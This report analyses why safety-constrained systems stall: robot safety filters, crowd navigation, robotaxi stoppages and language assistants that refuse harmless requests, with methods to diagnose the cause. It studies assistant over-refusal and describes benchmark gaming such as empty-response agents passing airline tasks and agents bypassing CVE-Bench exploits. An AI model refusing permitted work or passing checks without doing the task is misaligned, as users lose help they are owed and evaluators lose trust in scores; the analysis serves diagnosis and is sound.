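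Most designers can tolerate a saddle point, but Mestres and colleagues also found worse cases. In one, a non-convex obstacle traps the robot under every controller that would otherwise bring it to the goal. In another, every point on a one-metre stretch of the boundary is a place where the robot stops.

### Circling and running away

A filtered robot can keep moving and still fail. In a three-dimensional example from Mestres and colleagues, the robot circles endlessly on the surface of a spherical obstacle, once every 6.3 seconds. Nearby paths lead away from this circle, so a small push would send the robot either past the obstacle or to a stop. In two dimensions, a large enough value of *a* rules out endless circling.

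Other filtered machines run away instead of freezing. Suppose a balancing machine's tilt grows at a rate equal to the tilt plus a correction y, and a safety rule requires y to stay at or above −1. From a tilt of 2, the tilt grows at a rate of at least 1 under any controller that obeys the rule, and the growth accelerates. A correction of −3 would bring the machine back, but the rule forbids it. Here the constraint is at fault, or at least incomplete, because no controller can obey it and keep the machine upright. Mestres and colleagues proved that every linear system with fewer controls than state variables has some safe region that causes this problem.

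Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, studied the same kind of failure, in which h stays positive while parts of the state that h does not measure grow without limit. They derived conditions that rule this out, including a high enough permitted rate of approach. They also note that a higher rate restricts the robot less but makes it act later and makes the filter more short-sighted.

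### Retuning the barrier

Many barrier functions describe the same safe region. For the round obstacle, an engineer whose robot freezes might naturally try multiplying h by 10, or by any function that is always positive, or choosing a different a.

Chen and colleagues proved that retuning does not remove the stops. On the edge of the safe region h is zero, so the value of a has no effect. The gradients of all suitable barrier functions also point in the same direction there, so each function yields the same rule, not to leave the safe region. The robot therefore behaves the same way there under all of them, and its unwanted stops are in the same places. For a filter that adjusts a separate controller, retuning also cannot turn an attracting stop into a saddle point, provided that the old and new barrier functions are related in ways such as the multiplication above.

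In the hand-worked example, raising a from 1 to 10 lets the robot approach at full speed until it is about 0.55 metres from the obstacle. It still ends up at (−1, 0), but it gets there sooner.

Retuning can change how many starting points lead to the trap. Chen and colleagues tested two barrier functions and two values of the parameter a around the same obstacle. The higher value enlarged the area from which the robot could reach its goal with the first function, but shrank it with the second. They found no simple rule for predicting which would happen.

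This complicates the test of loosening a constraint to see whether the agent moves again. Shrinking the round obstacle's radius from 1 to 0.5 loosens the constraint considerably, but the agent still stops, now at (−0.5, 0). Changing the desired motion does work, for example with a planner that chooses a route around the obstacle before the filter acts, so the agent's stopping does not mean that the task is impossible.

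### Robots in crowds

A robot moving through a crowd has to predict where the moving obstacles will be. The *freezing robot problem* arises when its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or swings back and forth between two directions. Trautman and Krause published one of the earliest analyses in 2010. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) summarise the two-step argument in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*.

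The first concerns uncertainty. Suppose a robot 0.5 metres wide meets a row of people walking towards it down a corridor, with gaps of 1.5 metres between them and no room by the walls. The robot predicts each person's path separately and allows for a sideways error that grows by 0.3 metres per second in each direction. Each predicted gap therefore shrinks by 0.6 metres per second and is too narrow for the robot after 1.7 seconds. If the people are three seconds away, the robot finds no safe path, although it would fit easily through the real gaps.

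More accurate predictions would solve this, but not in a denser crowd. If the gaps are only 0.4 metres wide, the robot cannot fit through even with a perfect forecast of where each person is heading. A human walker would get through because the people on either side would each shift 5 centimetres. A planner that treats people as obstacles with fixed paths cannot account for this, so it stops or makes a long detour. Trautman and Krause concluded that the robot needs a joint model, in which people and robot make room for each other.

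On this account, the rule against collisions is right and the prediction model is wrong. But this conclusion depends on people moving aside. If a designer is unwilling to rely on that, perhaps because the robot is heavy or the people are hospital patients, stopping in front of a 0.4-metre gap is correct.

Fan and colleagues tested three navigation systems among simulated crowds in a corridor, a supermarket and an airport. They counted a robot as frozen if its forward speed stayed below 0.2 metres per second for 10 seconds, and as lost if its estimate of its own position stayed more than 3 metres off for 10 seconds. The first system used a conventional planner. The second used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to avoid nearby people, but was otherwise the same. The third added a way to recover when lost, by heading for places with distinctive features.

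| System | Scene | Frozen | Lost | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Corridor | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| Conventional | Supermarket | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Conventional | Airport | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| Learned | Corridor | 17% | 63% | 20% |
| Learned | Supermarket | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| Learned | Airport | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| Learned, with recovery | Corridor | 3% | 36% | 61% |
| Learned, with recovery | Supermarket | 12% | 20% | 68% |
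| Learned, with recovery | Airport | 28% | 10% | 62% |

The learned policy nearly eliminated freezing in the airport, but three-quarters of its runs failed because the robot got lost. The version with recovery froze more often there but reached the goal far more often. A low freezing rate alone is therefore a poor measure of success.

Some of the conventional system's freezes may have come from trouble locating itself rather than from avoiding collisions. When its position estimate was uncertain, that robot turned on the spot to look for landmarks, and in a dense crowd it could keep turning without finding any. Better predictions of pedestrians' movements would not have prevented such freezes.

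*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tries to prevent freezes by acting earlier. Its method predicts where approaching pedestrians will be a short time later, draws a boundary around those positions, and steers the robot away before it enters the enclosed area. The method does not assume that people will make room.

In the Frozone trials, a single pedestrian walked towards the robot at 1 metre per second and stopped in front of it. When the pedestrian started 3 metres away, three earlier methods froze in every trial. At 4 metres, they froze in 87%, 100% and 81% of trials. Frozone never froze at either distance. One person does not block a room, so the robots using the earlier methods had a safe way past but reacted too late to use it.

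Crowds were harder for Frozone, which, combined with a learned policy, reached its goal without a collision in 60% to 80% of runs in four simulated crowds. The best earlier method in each scene succeeded in 40% to 80% of runs, and in one scene it did slightly better than Frozone. Frozone is meant for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and above that density it hands control to the learned policy. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that nobody can eliminate freezing without human cooperation, which supports Trautman and Krause's conclusion for dense crowds. These results come from 2018 and 2020, so they help explain the problem but do not show how often current robots freeze.

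### Constraints added after training

A robot may also stall because its controller never learned to work under the filter. In *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated warehouse, where a mobile robot with an arm had to collect and deliver items without hitting a forklift. The robot had three learned controllers, for moving, grasping and placing, and switched between them using a set of rules called a *behaviour tree*.

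The researchers added constraints that forbid each controller from undoing finished steps, for example by dropping an item the robot has just picked up. A learned model predicts which actions would eventually break a constraint and blocks them. The model resembles a learned safety critic, although most of the constraints protect progress rather than safety.

They trained one set of controllers on the task reward alone, another with an added penalty for breaking the constraints, and a third with the constraints enforced throughout training. They tested the first two sets with and without the constraints, over 1,000 episodes each. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the robot lost an item it was supposed to be holding.

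| Training | Constraints in test | Success | Out of time | Other failure | Lost an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | No | 78% | 3% | 19% | 55% |
| Reward only | Yes | 44% | 31% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Reward and penalty | No | 83% | 1% | 16% | 14% |
| Reward and penalty | Yes | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1% |
| Constraints throughout | Yes | 93% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

Adding the constraints to the reward-only controllers almost stopped them from losing items, but made them run out of time ten times as often. Rietz and colleagues explain that a placing controller, for example, may have learned to finish by dropping the item from too high. When the constraint blocks that action, the controller has no other way to finish and waits until the time limit.

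Controllers trained under the constraints succeeded 93% of the time, so the constraints did not force the fall from 78% to 44%. These controllers also took fewer steps on average than any of the others.

The penalty-trained controllers lost only one percentage point of success when the constraints were enforced. They already obeyed the constraints much more often, so enforcement had less to block. This suggests that counting how often the existing controller would trigger a filter is an easy check to run before installing one. Two sets of controllers in one simulated warehouse are not enough to establish a general rule, though.

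In a second experiment, adding a constraint fixed a freeze. A simulated robot had to reach a goal on the far side of an unsafe area. A goal controller drove it straight towards the goal and into the area, where a safety controller took over and drove it back out. This cycle repeated indefinitely. When Rietz and colleagues trained the goal controller under a constraint against entering the area, it learned to steer the robot around it.

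The constraint had to account for future violations because a robot on the slope beside the unsafe area would lose control and slide in. The slope itself was not unsafe, so a rule that blocked only immediate violations would have let the robot step onto it.

### Constraint, prediction or short-sighted filter

Each of the three causes can leave a robot standing motionless in front of a row of people. Suppose its planner must keep the robot at least 0.5 metres from the centre of each person. By Sathyamoorthy and colleagues' definition, two people less than 1 metre apart then block the way between them.

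If the people stand 0.9 metres apart and the row fills the corridor, the constraint causes the freeze. A required distance of 0.45 metres would just let the robot through. The constraint is also misspecified if its designer would accept a robot passing that close. The balancing machine's constraint likewise caused its failure, since no controller that obeyed the rule could have saved it.

If the people stand 1.2 metres apart, the robot can pass between them without violating the constraint. But if it adds 0.15 metres to each person's required distance to allow for forecast errors, it needs 1.3 metres and stays where it is. The prediction model then causes the freeze, as it does in Trautman and Krause's crowds when people would make room. Relaxing the 0.5-metre rule would get the robot moving, but it would also let it pass too close to people whenever its forecasts were accurate.

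If the row is only 3 metres long and there is open floor at both ends, the robot stays because the filter cancels its forward motion without searching for a way around. Neither the constraint nor the forecast is the cause. The stops at the round obstacle and the flat block and the freezes in front of a single pedestrian happen for the same reason. In Chen and colleagues' simulation the controller also contributed, because its strong sideways correction turned a harmless saddle point into a point where the robot gets stuck.

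The warehouse robot that ran out of time fits none of these descriptions, because its controllers had learned a method that the constraints later prohibited.

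## Driverless cars that stop and assistants that refuse needlessly

Outsiders cannot rerun a company's robotaxi fleet under a looser rule, and companies seldom publish the rules their cars or chatbots follow. When caution makes a product in use stop working, outsiders must infer the cause from incident reports, company statements and the repairs that followed. These records are patchy, but they document the harm a machine can do to other people by standing still, which most of the simulated tasks leave out.

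### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars on those streets. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that a car that is unsure whether to go can ask a remote worker for confirmation, and then waits until someone answers. These cars often had a way forward but lacked confirmation to take it, unlike a robot that freezes in a crowd because it finds no safe path.

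Answers normally come quickly, but from about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

A modest rise in requests can cause this. Suppose the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars wait very little. At 50, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. The real figures are not public. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority.

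Waymo told the commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They logged 1,593 stops, about two per car, in which a car could not proceed without outside help for at least two minutes. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 by SFCTA's count, people had to retrieve the car by hand. SFCTA also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars. The 1,593 stops include some that happened for other reasons, such as congestion, and Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help.

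Some of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes three cases. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another car at the burning substation to make room for more units. A third blocked a fire crew heading to a fire in Chinatown. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the Chinatown car at 5:46 p.m., and seven minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo's hotline.

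Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours. The city received 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but did not move cars that were already stuck.

### Finding the cause

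Cars did not generally need to wait long at dark intersections to be safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Signals had begun to fail by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them in the first few hours. The cars presumably followed the same rule at 2 p.m. as at 6 p.m., but the remote staff had far more requests to answer by the evening.

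This is the closest the episode comes to a controlled comparison, but it is only a rough one. By 6 p.m. it was dark and the streets were more congested, so the intersections may have become harder to judge. The 7,000 crossings may also include some that remote staff had confirmed, so they don't prove that the cars could have managed every intersection alone.

Waymo's fixes targeted the cars' requests for remote assistance. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and reduces their need to ask for help. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

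Waymo also wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adjusting them to its current scale. This is unusually direct evidence of a designer's view of its own rule. Waymo still wanted its cars to avoid entering intersections wrongly, but no longer thought they needed to ask for confirmation so often. The fallback had also relied on quick answers, which was reasonable when the fleet or the outage was small.

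Faster answers might not have cleared every street. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

The city asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with the size of a company's fleet. In Insurance Journal (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly called for proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address.

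### Wuhan, March 2026

Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of its cars stopped in the road in Wuhan and could not move (Reuters, 2026). Police blamed a "system failure" and said that nobody was hurt. But stopping was dangerous. AP described passengers stranded in fast-moving traffic, and Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions and cars stuck on an expressway.

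The most specific account, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the stop to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform. This triggered a "minimal risk" routine that halted each car where it was. Several rear-end crashes followed because drivers behind could not react in time, and one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road.

This account is plausible but unconfirmed. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a customer service agent told one passenger that the problem was a network fault, but the passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system. As of September, Baidu had not published the cause or the details of its repairs.

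If the account is right, the main fault was the fallback of stopping, because a stationary car in a fast lane is not safe. Pulling over using the car's own sensors would have been safer wherever there was room. More remote staff would not have helped, because the cars had lost their connection to the staff. In San Francisco, by contrast, the cars could still drive and were waiting for an answer.

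Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan the next day. It returned in August in a few outlying districts with simpler traffic. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and resumed in July.

A new national standard deals with the fallback more directly. The version officials submitted for approval in June requires a car's own system to respond sensibly when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网. Internet Info Agency (2026) adds that cars designed to drive without a human must manage risks without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself. A strict reading of these requirements would also forbid a car from waiting indefinitely at a dark signal for a remote worker. The rules take effect on 1 July 2027, and models already approved have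 another 13 months to comply, according to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) described a draft in February, so the standard was not simply a response to Wuhan.

### Stops with other causes

Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026 because they had run out of charge. To a driver stuck behind one, this would have looked much like the December stoppage, but less cautious cars would also have run out of charge.

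In November, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when heavy rain flooded San Francisco's streets with up to three feet of water (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). Stopping short of deep water may have been correct. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) lists driving through dangerous floodwater among the fleet's other recent failures.

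The same month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars for two faults (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and others had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Connecting the second fault to Waymo's earlier effort to make its cars more decisive at dark signals would be guesswork. But dark signals and hand signals can occur together, because police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the December blackout. An engineer who made the cars less hesitant and then counted only stoppages would not notice if they had also begun to drive past police officers.

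The basic facts of a stoppage can be hard to establish. Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand, while the city found at least four in which they had moved stuck driverless cars. The city says its records miss many incidents because staff were dealing with the emergency instead of writing reports. It also cannot see how long each stop lasted or where it happened, because Waymo claims confidentiality for that data. No second fleet with a different confirmation rule drove through the same blackout, so nobody can calculate how much of the delay the rule caused.

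### Training an assistant to limit harm

A language assistant's usual fallback is to refuse. Researchers have published more about how assistants learn to refuse than car companies have about their cars' fallbacks. Some of the training methods use a Lagrange multiplier, as those for the simulated robots do. The best known of these is Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) explains how it works.

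People compare pairs of responses to the same request, choosing the more helpful one in some comparisons and the more harmful one in others. One model learns a helpfulness score r from these choices, and another learns a harm score c. The scores are fitted so that a response with a helpfulness score 2 points higher than another's would win the comparison about 88% of the time. The assistant then trains to maximise

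$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where x is the request, y is the response and λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit on average harm. The last term penalises the assistant for drifting away from the model it started as, π_ref, and β sets the strength of that penalty. For a fixed λ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

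$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}.$$

This formula shows how a mistake in the harm score can produce refusals. Suppose someone asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A correct answer has a helpfulness of 2 and a refusal has a helpfulness of 0. Both are harmless and should have a harm score of −1, but the harm model reacts to the word "kill" and gives the answer +1. If the starting model is equally likely to answer or refuse, and β is 0.1, the trained assistant behaves as follows:

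| Multiplier | Chance of answering, wrong harm score | Chance of answering, correct harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1.0 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1.1 | 12% | almost 100% |

With the wrong score, a small increase in the multiplier turns an assistant that usually answers into one that usually refuses. The multiplier would make no difference with the correct score, because the answer and the refusal are equally harmless. Loosening the harm limit could get the assistant to answer again, but it would also permit more harmful answers to other requests.

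Safe RLHF limits the average harm of responses because it is hard to train a model to make every possible response safe. Harm scores can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If a refusal scores −3 and an ordinary harmless answer scores −1, each needless refusal lowers the total by 2. Two needless refusals would then let another answer be 4 points more harmful without raising the average. An assistant could so refuse too often and still give some dangerous answers, much like the robot that idles in most episodes and takes the shortcut in the rest.

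### One assistant under four limits

Du and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without first building a separate scoring model. They use DPO to train one model on the helpfulness comparisons, then use that model in place of a helpfulness score while training the final assistant on the harm comparisons. The simplest version keeps the multiplier fixed. Another starts from an assistant trained with a multiplier of 2, then adjusts the multiplier for 20 training steps, using an existing harm model to check the assistant against a limit.

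They trained the adjusted version under four limits and scored the responses with a separate pair of models. Harmlessness is the harm score with its sign reversed, so higher is better in both columns:

| Limit on harm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

As expected, loosening the limit made the assistant more helpful and less harmless. But raising the limit by only 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, added 5.7 points of helpfulness, almost as much as raising it by another 0.1 did. A jump this steep in such short training runs may reflect unstable training more than a real property of the limit.

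Helpfulness did not have to fall so low under the strict limits. If an operator sent 68% of requests to the assistant trained at 1.6 and the rest to the one trained at 1.4, average harmlessness would be about −3.0, the same as for the assistant trained at 1.495. Average helpfulness would be about −2.8 instead of −10.0.

Du and colleagues' assistant did better still with the multiplier fixed at 3, scoring 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness. It beat the three stricter settings in the table on both measures. This is nearly a witness policy, but one model scored these responses and a different one enforced the limit during training, so we can't tell from the scores which assistants met their limits.

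The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's main comparison, in which the adjusted version at a limit of 1.495 clearly outperformed a method that roughly matched the fixed multiplier of 3. The two experiments may have differed in some way that affected the scores.

The scores also don't show how often the assistants refused. A helpfulness score of −12 could come from refusals, evasions or garbled text. Most of the test requests were about sensitive subjects, where a refusal may be the right response. Perhaps for this reason, when Du and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge instead, it tended to rate the safer assistants as more helpful too.

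### Refusing harmless requests

*Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests. Measuring it requires a separate set of harmless requests, because an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. Similarly, a robot can earn credit on some benchmarks by doing nothing.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built an early test set, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, including the question about the Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because an assistant that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone. OR-Bench, from 2024, is a larger test set with about 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not.

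XSTest also helped to locate one cause of needless refusals. Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when it ran with its original system prompt, a standing set of instructions that told it to be safe. Without those instructions, the same model refused 14%, so the instructions caused the difference. Its training probably accounts for many of the remaining refusals. These figures are too old to be good evidence about current assistants.

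Training data can have the same effect. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues varied the number of safety examples in a model's training. A few hundred made the model much safer, but too many made it refuse harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones.

A shortage of helpfulness data may also contribute to needless refusals. Du and colleagues kept the multiplier at 3 and the harm comparisons unchanged, but cut the helpfulness comparisons from about 27,000 to about 270. Harmlessness rose from 10.60 to 12.12, and helpfulness fell from 0.14 to −0.69. An engineer who saw only the final assistant might have concluded that the multiplier was too high. But the drop in helpfulness was small compared with the differences between the four limits.

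Sometimes a separate filter causes a refusal when the assistant alone would have answered, so retraining the assistant will not help. Engineers can test for this by running the same assistant with and without the filter. Researchers at Anthropic did so in 2025 with classifiers that screen both requests and responses. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a separate automated test, they cut the success rate of attempts to extract dangerous information from 86% to 4.4%.

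### Refusing on purpose

Some refusals that look needless are deliberate. Suppose a detailed answer is worth 1 point to an honest person, but one asker in a thousand would use it to do 5,000 points of harm. Answering is then worth 0.999 − 5, or about −4 points per request, so the assistant should refuse even though 999 people out of 1,000 had a good reason to ask. Each of them would see an over-refusal, and so would anyone who tested the assistant only on innocent requests. The constraint behind such a refusal is restrictive but may be correctly specified. Waymo could defend its confirmation checks in the same way, since a single wrong move into a dark intersection could kill someone.

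This defence assumes that the assistant must either answer fully or refuse. A general answer without the dangerous details might give an honest person half a point of benefit and add only 100 points of harm in the wrong hands. It would then average about 0.4 points per request, which is better than refusing.

OpenAI adopted this approach, which it calls *safe completion*, for GPT-5 in 2025. It had trained earlier models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. For safe completion, it scores the response instead. Responses that break the safety policy lose reward, with larger penalties for more serious violations. Responses that follow the policy get more reward the more helpful they are, and a refusal can get some reward by offering a useful alternative.

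OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares GPT-5, which was trained with safe completion, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. It also compares the two training methods in a controlled experiment. Safe completion made the models safer, especially on requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. It also made the remaining failures less severe and the models substantially more helpful. Since safety and helpfulness both improved, some of the helpfulness lost under the earlier method had not made the models any safer.

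## Telling the causes apart

A robot may stand still because the constraint, the cost signal or the learner is at fault, or because standing still is correct. Its behaviour is the same in all four cases, so watching it does not reveal the cause. Each of the three faults needs a different repair.

### How much a collapse proves

Collapse supports the claim that a constraint forbids too much only so far as collapse is likelier under such a constraint than under a sound one. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Let M mean that the constraint forbids too much, M̄ that it does not, and C that the agent collapses. Then

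$$\frac{P(M\mid C)}{P(\bar M\mid C)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\bar M)}\times\frac{P(C\mid M)}{P(C\mid \bar M)}.$$

Suppose one constraint in five forbids too much, and 80% of those make the learner collapse. If the learner also collapses under 40% of sound constraints, a collapse raises the probability that the constraint is at fault from 20% to only 33%. If it collapses under 4% of sound constraints, the probability rises to 83%. An engineer therefore has to know how often the learner fails on its own before blaming the constraint. That failure rate can be very high. All 343 of Roy and colleagues' penalty settings failed under three constraints that a later agent obeyed while doing the task.

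The opposite mistake is to treat a working agent as proof that its constraint is sound. Suppose a rule limits the force at a robot arm's gripper, but the main danger is being hit by the elbow. The arm can do its job and stay within the limit while hitting people with its elbow. Even a constraint that is too strict may not make the policy collapse. If the robot's island has an inland route four steps longer than the shore route, a rule requiring two cells of clearance from the water only makes the robot take the longer route, so nobody has a reason to question the rule.

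The fault can also lie outside the constraint, the cost signal and the learner. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that choose what kind of step a language-model agent takes next, such as looking something up or handing the conversation to a human. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the controllers chose to hand off at all 6,771 decisions, which made it look as if they had learned nothing.

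In fact, they had learned their training labels correctly. To label each option, the researchers copied a conversation, forced that option, and let the agent continue for a fixed number of turns. But the benchmark's scorer gives zero to any conversation that neither the agent nor the user has ended, so every option that ran into the cutoff scored zero. Only a handoff could score more, because it ends the conversation by itself. Cutting off one conversation that was going well and scoring it would have exposed the problem before training.

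The researchers decided against relabelling the unfinished conversations as finished because they considered that fabrication. They suggest running each copy to its natural end or grading the unfinished ones on the state of the database. They have done neither, so nobody yet knows whether the controllers can choose well on these tasks.

### Doing nothing as a baseline

The easiest test is to run a policy that does nothing and record its return and cost. If the trained agent earns about the same return, it has collapsed. A much lower return, like that of the failing ants, indicates a different fault. If the do-nothing policy exceeds the cost limit, the limit is too low or the cost signal includes costs that the agent cannot avoid by waiting. If the do-nothing policy earns a good return, the reward function is rewarding inaction.

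Benchmarks for language-model agents can have this last fault. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, tests agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop under written company rules. It measures success mainly by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in. Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse, leaving the database unchanged.

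An agent that says nothing also leaves the database as it was. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of *τ-bench*'s airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The empty agent passed 6% of the shop tasks. *τ-bench* also accepted some answers that merely contained the right text, so an agent that printed the whole database would have passed another 2% of the airline tasks.

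Given these figures, an airline score of 38% could come from an agent that does nothing, or from one that handles more than half of the solvable requests and wrongly grants every impossible one. The figures do not show that GPT-4o was worse than an agent that does nothing, because the two may have passed quite different tasks.

Later work found a similar fault at a smaller scale. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run satisfies 5 of the 115 shop tasks (about 4%) because those tasks require neither a database change nor an answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a case from a different benchmark in which an assistant read a chapter it was supposed to summarise and then stopped. It received a perfect score, even though the benchmark's own validity check had marked the empty submission invalid.

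Deleting the impossible tasks would be a poor fix because it would favour agents that never refuse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) chose τ²-bench partly because refusal is the correct response in many of its tasks. The database check cannot distinguish an agent that looked up the ticket and declined from one that never replied. Designers can score the impossible tasks separately from the rest, or require the agent to tell the customer why it refused.

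A March 2026 release of τ²-bench partly fixed this problem. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), most shop tasks can now include extra conditions that a language model checks, but only 40 do. The airline tasks keep the old checks, so an empty run can presumably still pass any airline task that needs no change and no particular answer.

The baseline misleads when "nothing" is ambiguous. For a parked robot it means staying put, but for a car at speed it could mean braking or holding the wheel still. A balancing machine that does nothing falls over. An engineer may therefore need to run several versions of the baseline. Averages can hide rare dangerous runs, so the distribution of costs is worth checking too.

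### Tests that need no new training

The next check is how much of the cost limit the frozen agent uses. If much of it is unused, that normally suggests that the learner is the cause, unless the reward favours inaction, the limit applies to every run, the policy cannot mix options, or pessimism acts as a second limit. The check gives no information when the limit is zero.

The training log usually also records the Lagrange multiplier. If the multiplier is still growing, either no policy can meet the limit as recorded or the learner has not found one that does. A falling multiplier suggests an earlier overshoot, and the agent may recover with more training. A multiplier of zero points to another cause. A steady positive multiplier fits a binding constraint, but under a zero limit it may be left over from early violations.

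Some learners set a separate multiplier for each state, so the engineer can see how the multiplier varies across states. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) explain in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such multipliers should end up small in states from which the agent can stay safe and large elsewhere. High values along a route that people use safely every day would therefore suggest an error in the cost signal or the multiplier network.

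Running a witness policy takes more work because somebody has to build one. It could be a human operator with a joystick, a hand-written route, or an agent that another learner trained. The engineer runs it with the same cost signal and limit. If it does the task within the limit, inaction was not the only option, and the collapse came from training.

Checking a strict limit requires many runs. If a witness completes 300 runs without a violation, the engineer can be 95% confident only that violations occur in fewer than about 1% of runs. The simulated hand, with a limit of 0.01 drops per episode, therefore needs at least roughly 300 runs. Failing to find a witness is weak evidence that none exists, since the task may be possible but hard.

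A constraint can still be misspecified when there is a successful witness. The two-cell rule, for example, allows the robot to walk inland but forbids an acceptable walk along the shore.

The engineer can also start training from the witness policy. If the agent keeps doing the task, it probably failed earlier because of poor exploration. If it drifts back into inaction, the updates are pushing it there, for example because the multiplier is too large or the cost estimate is too high.

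Running a known solution can test the scorer too. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers recommends an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. While following that advice on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in websites, they noticed that agents passed one kind of attack every time because they could reach the target server directly without exploiting anything.

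### Tests that require retraining

Retraining under a looser limit shows whether the limit affects return, though return may rise only because the looser limit made training easier. If return stays near zero at every limit, the cause is more likely to be the learner, the reward or the data.

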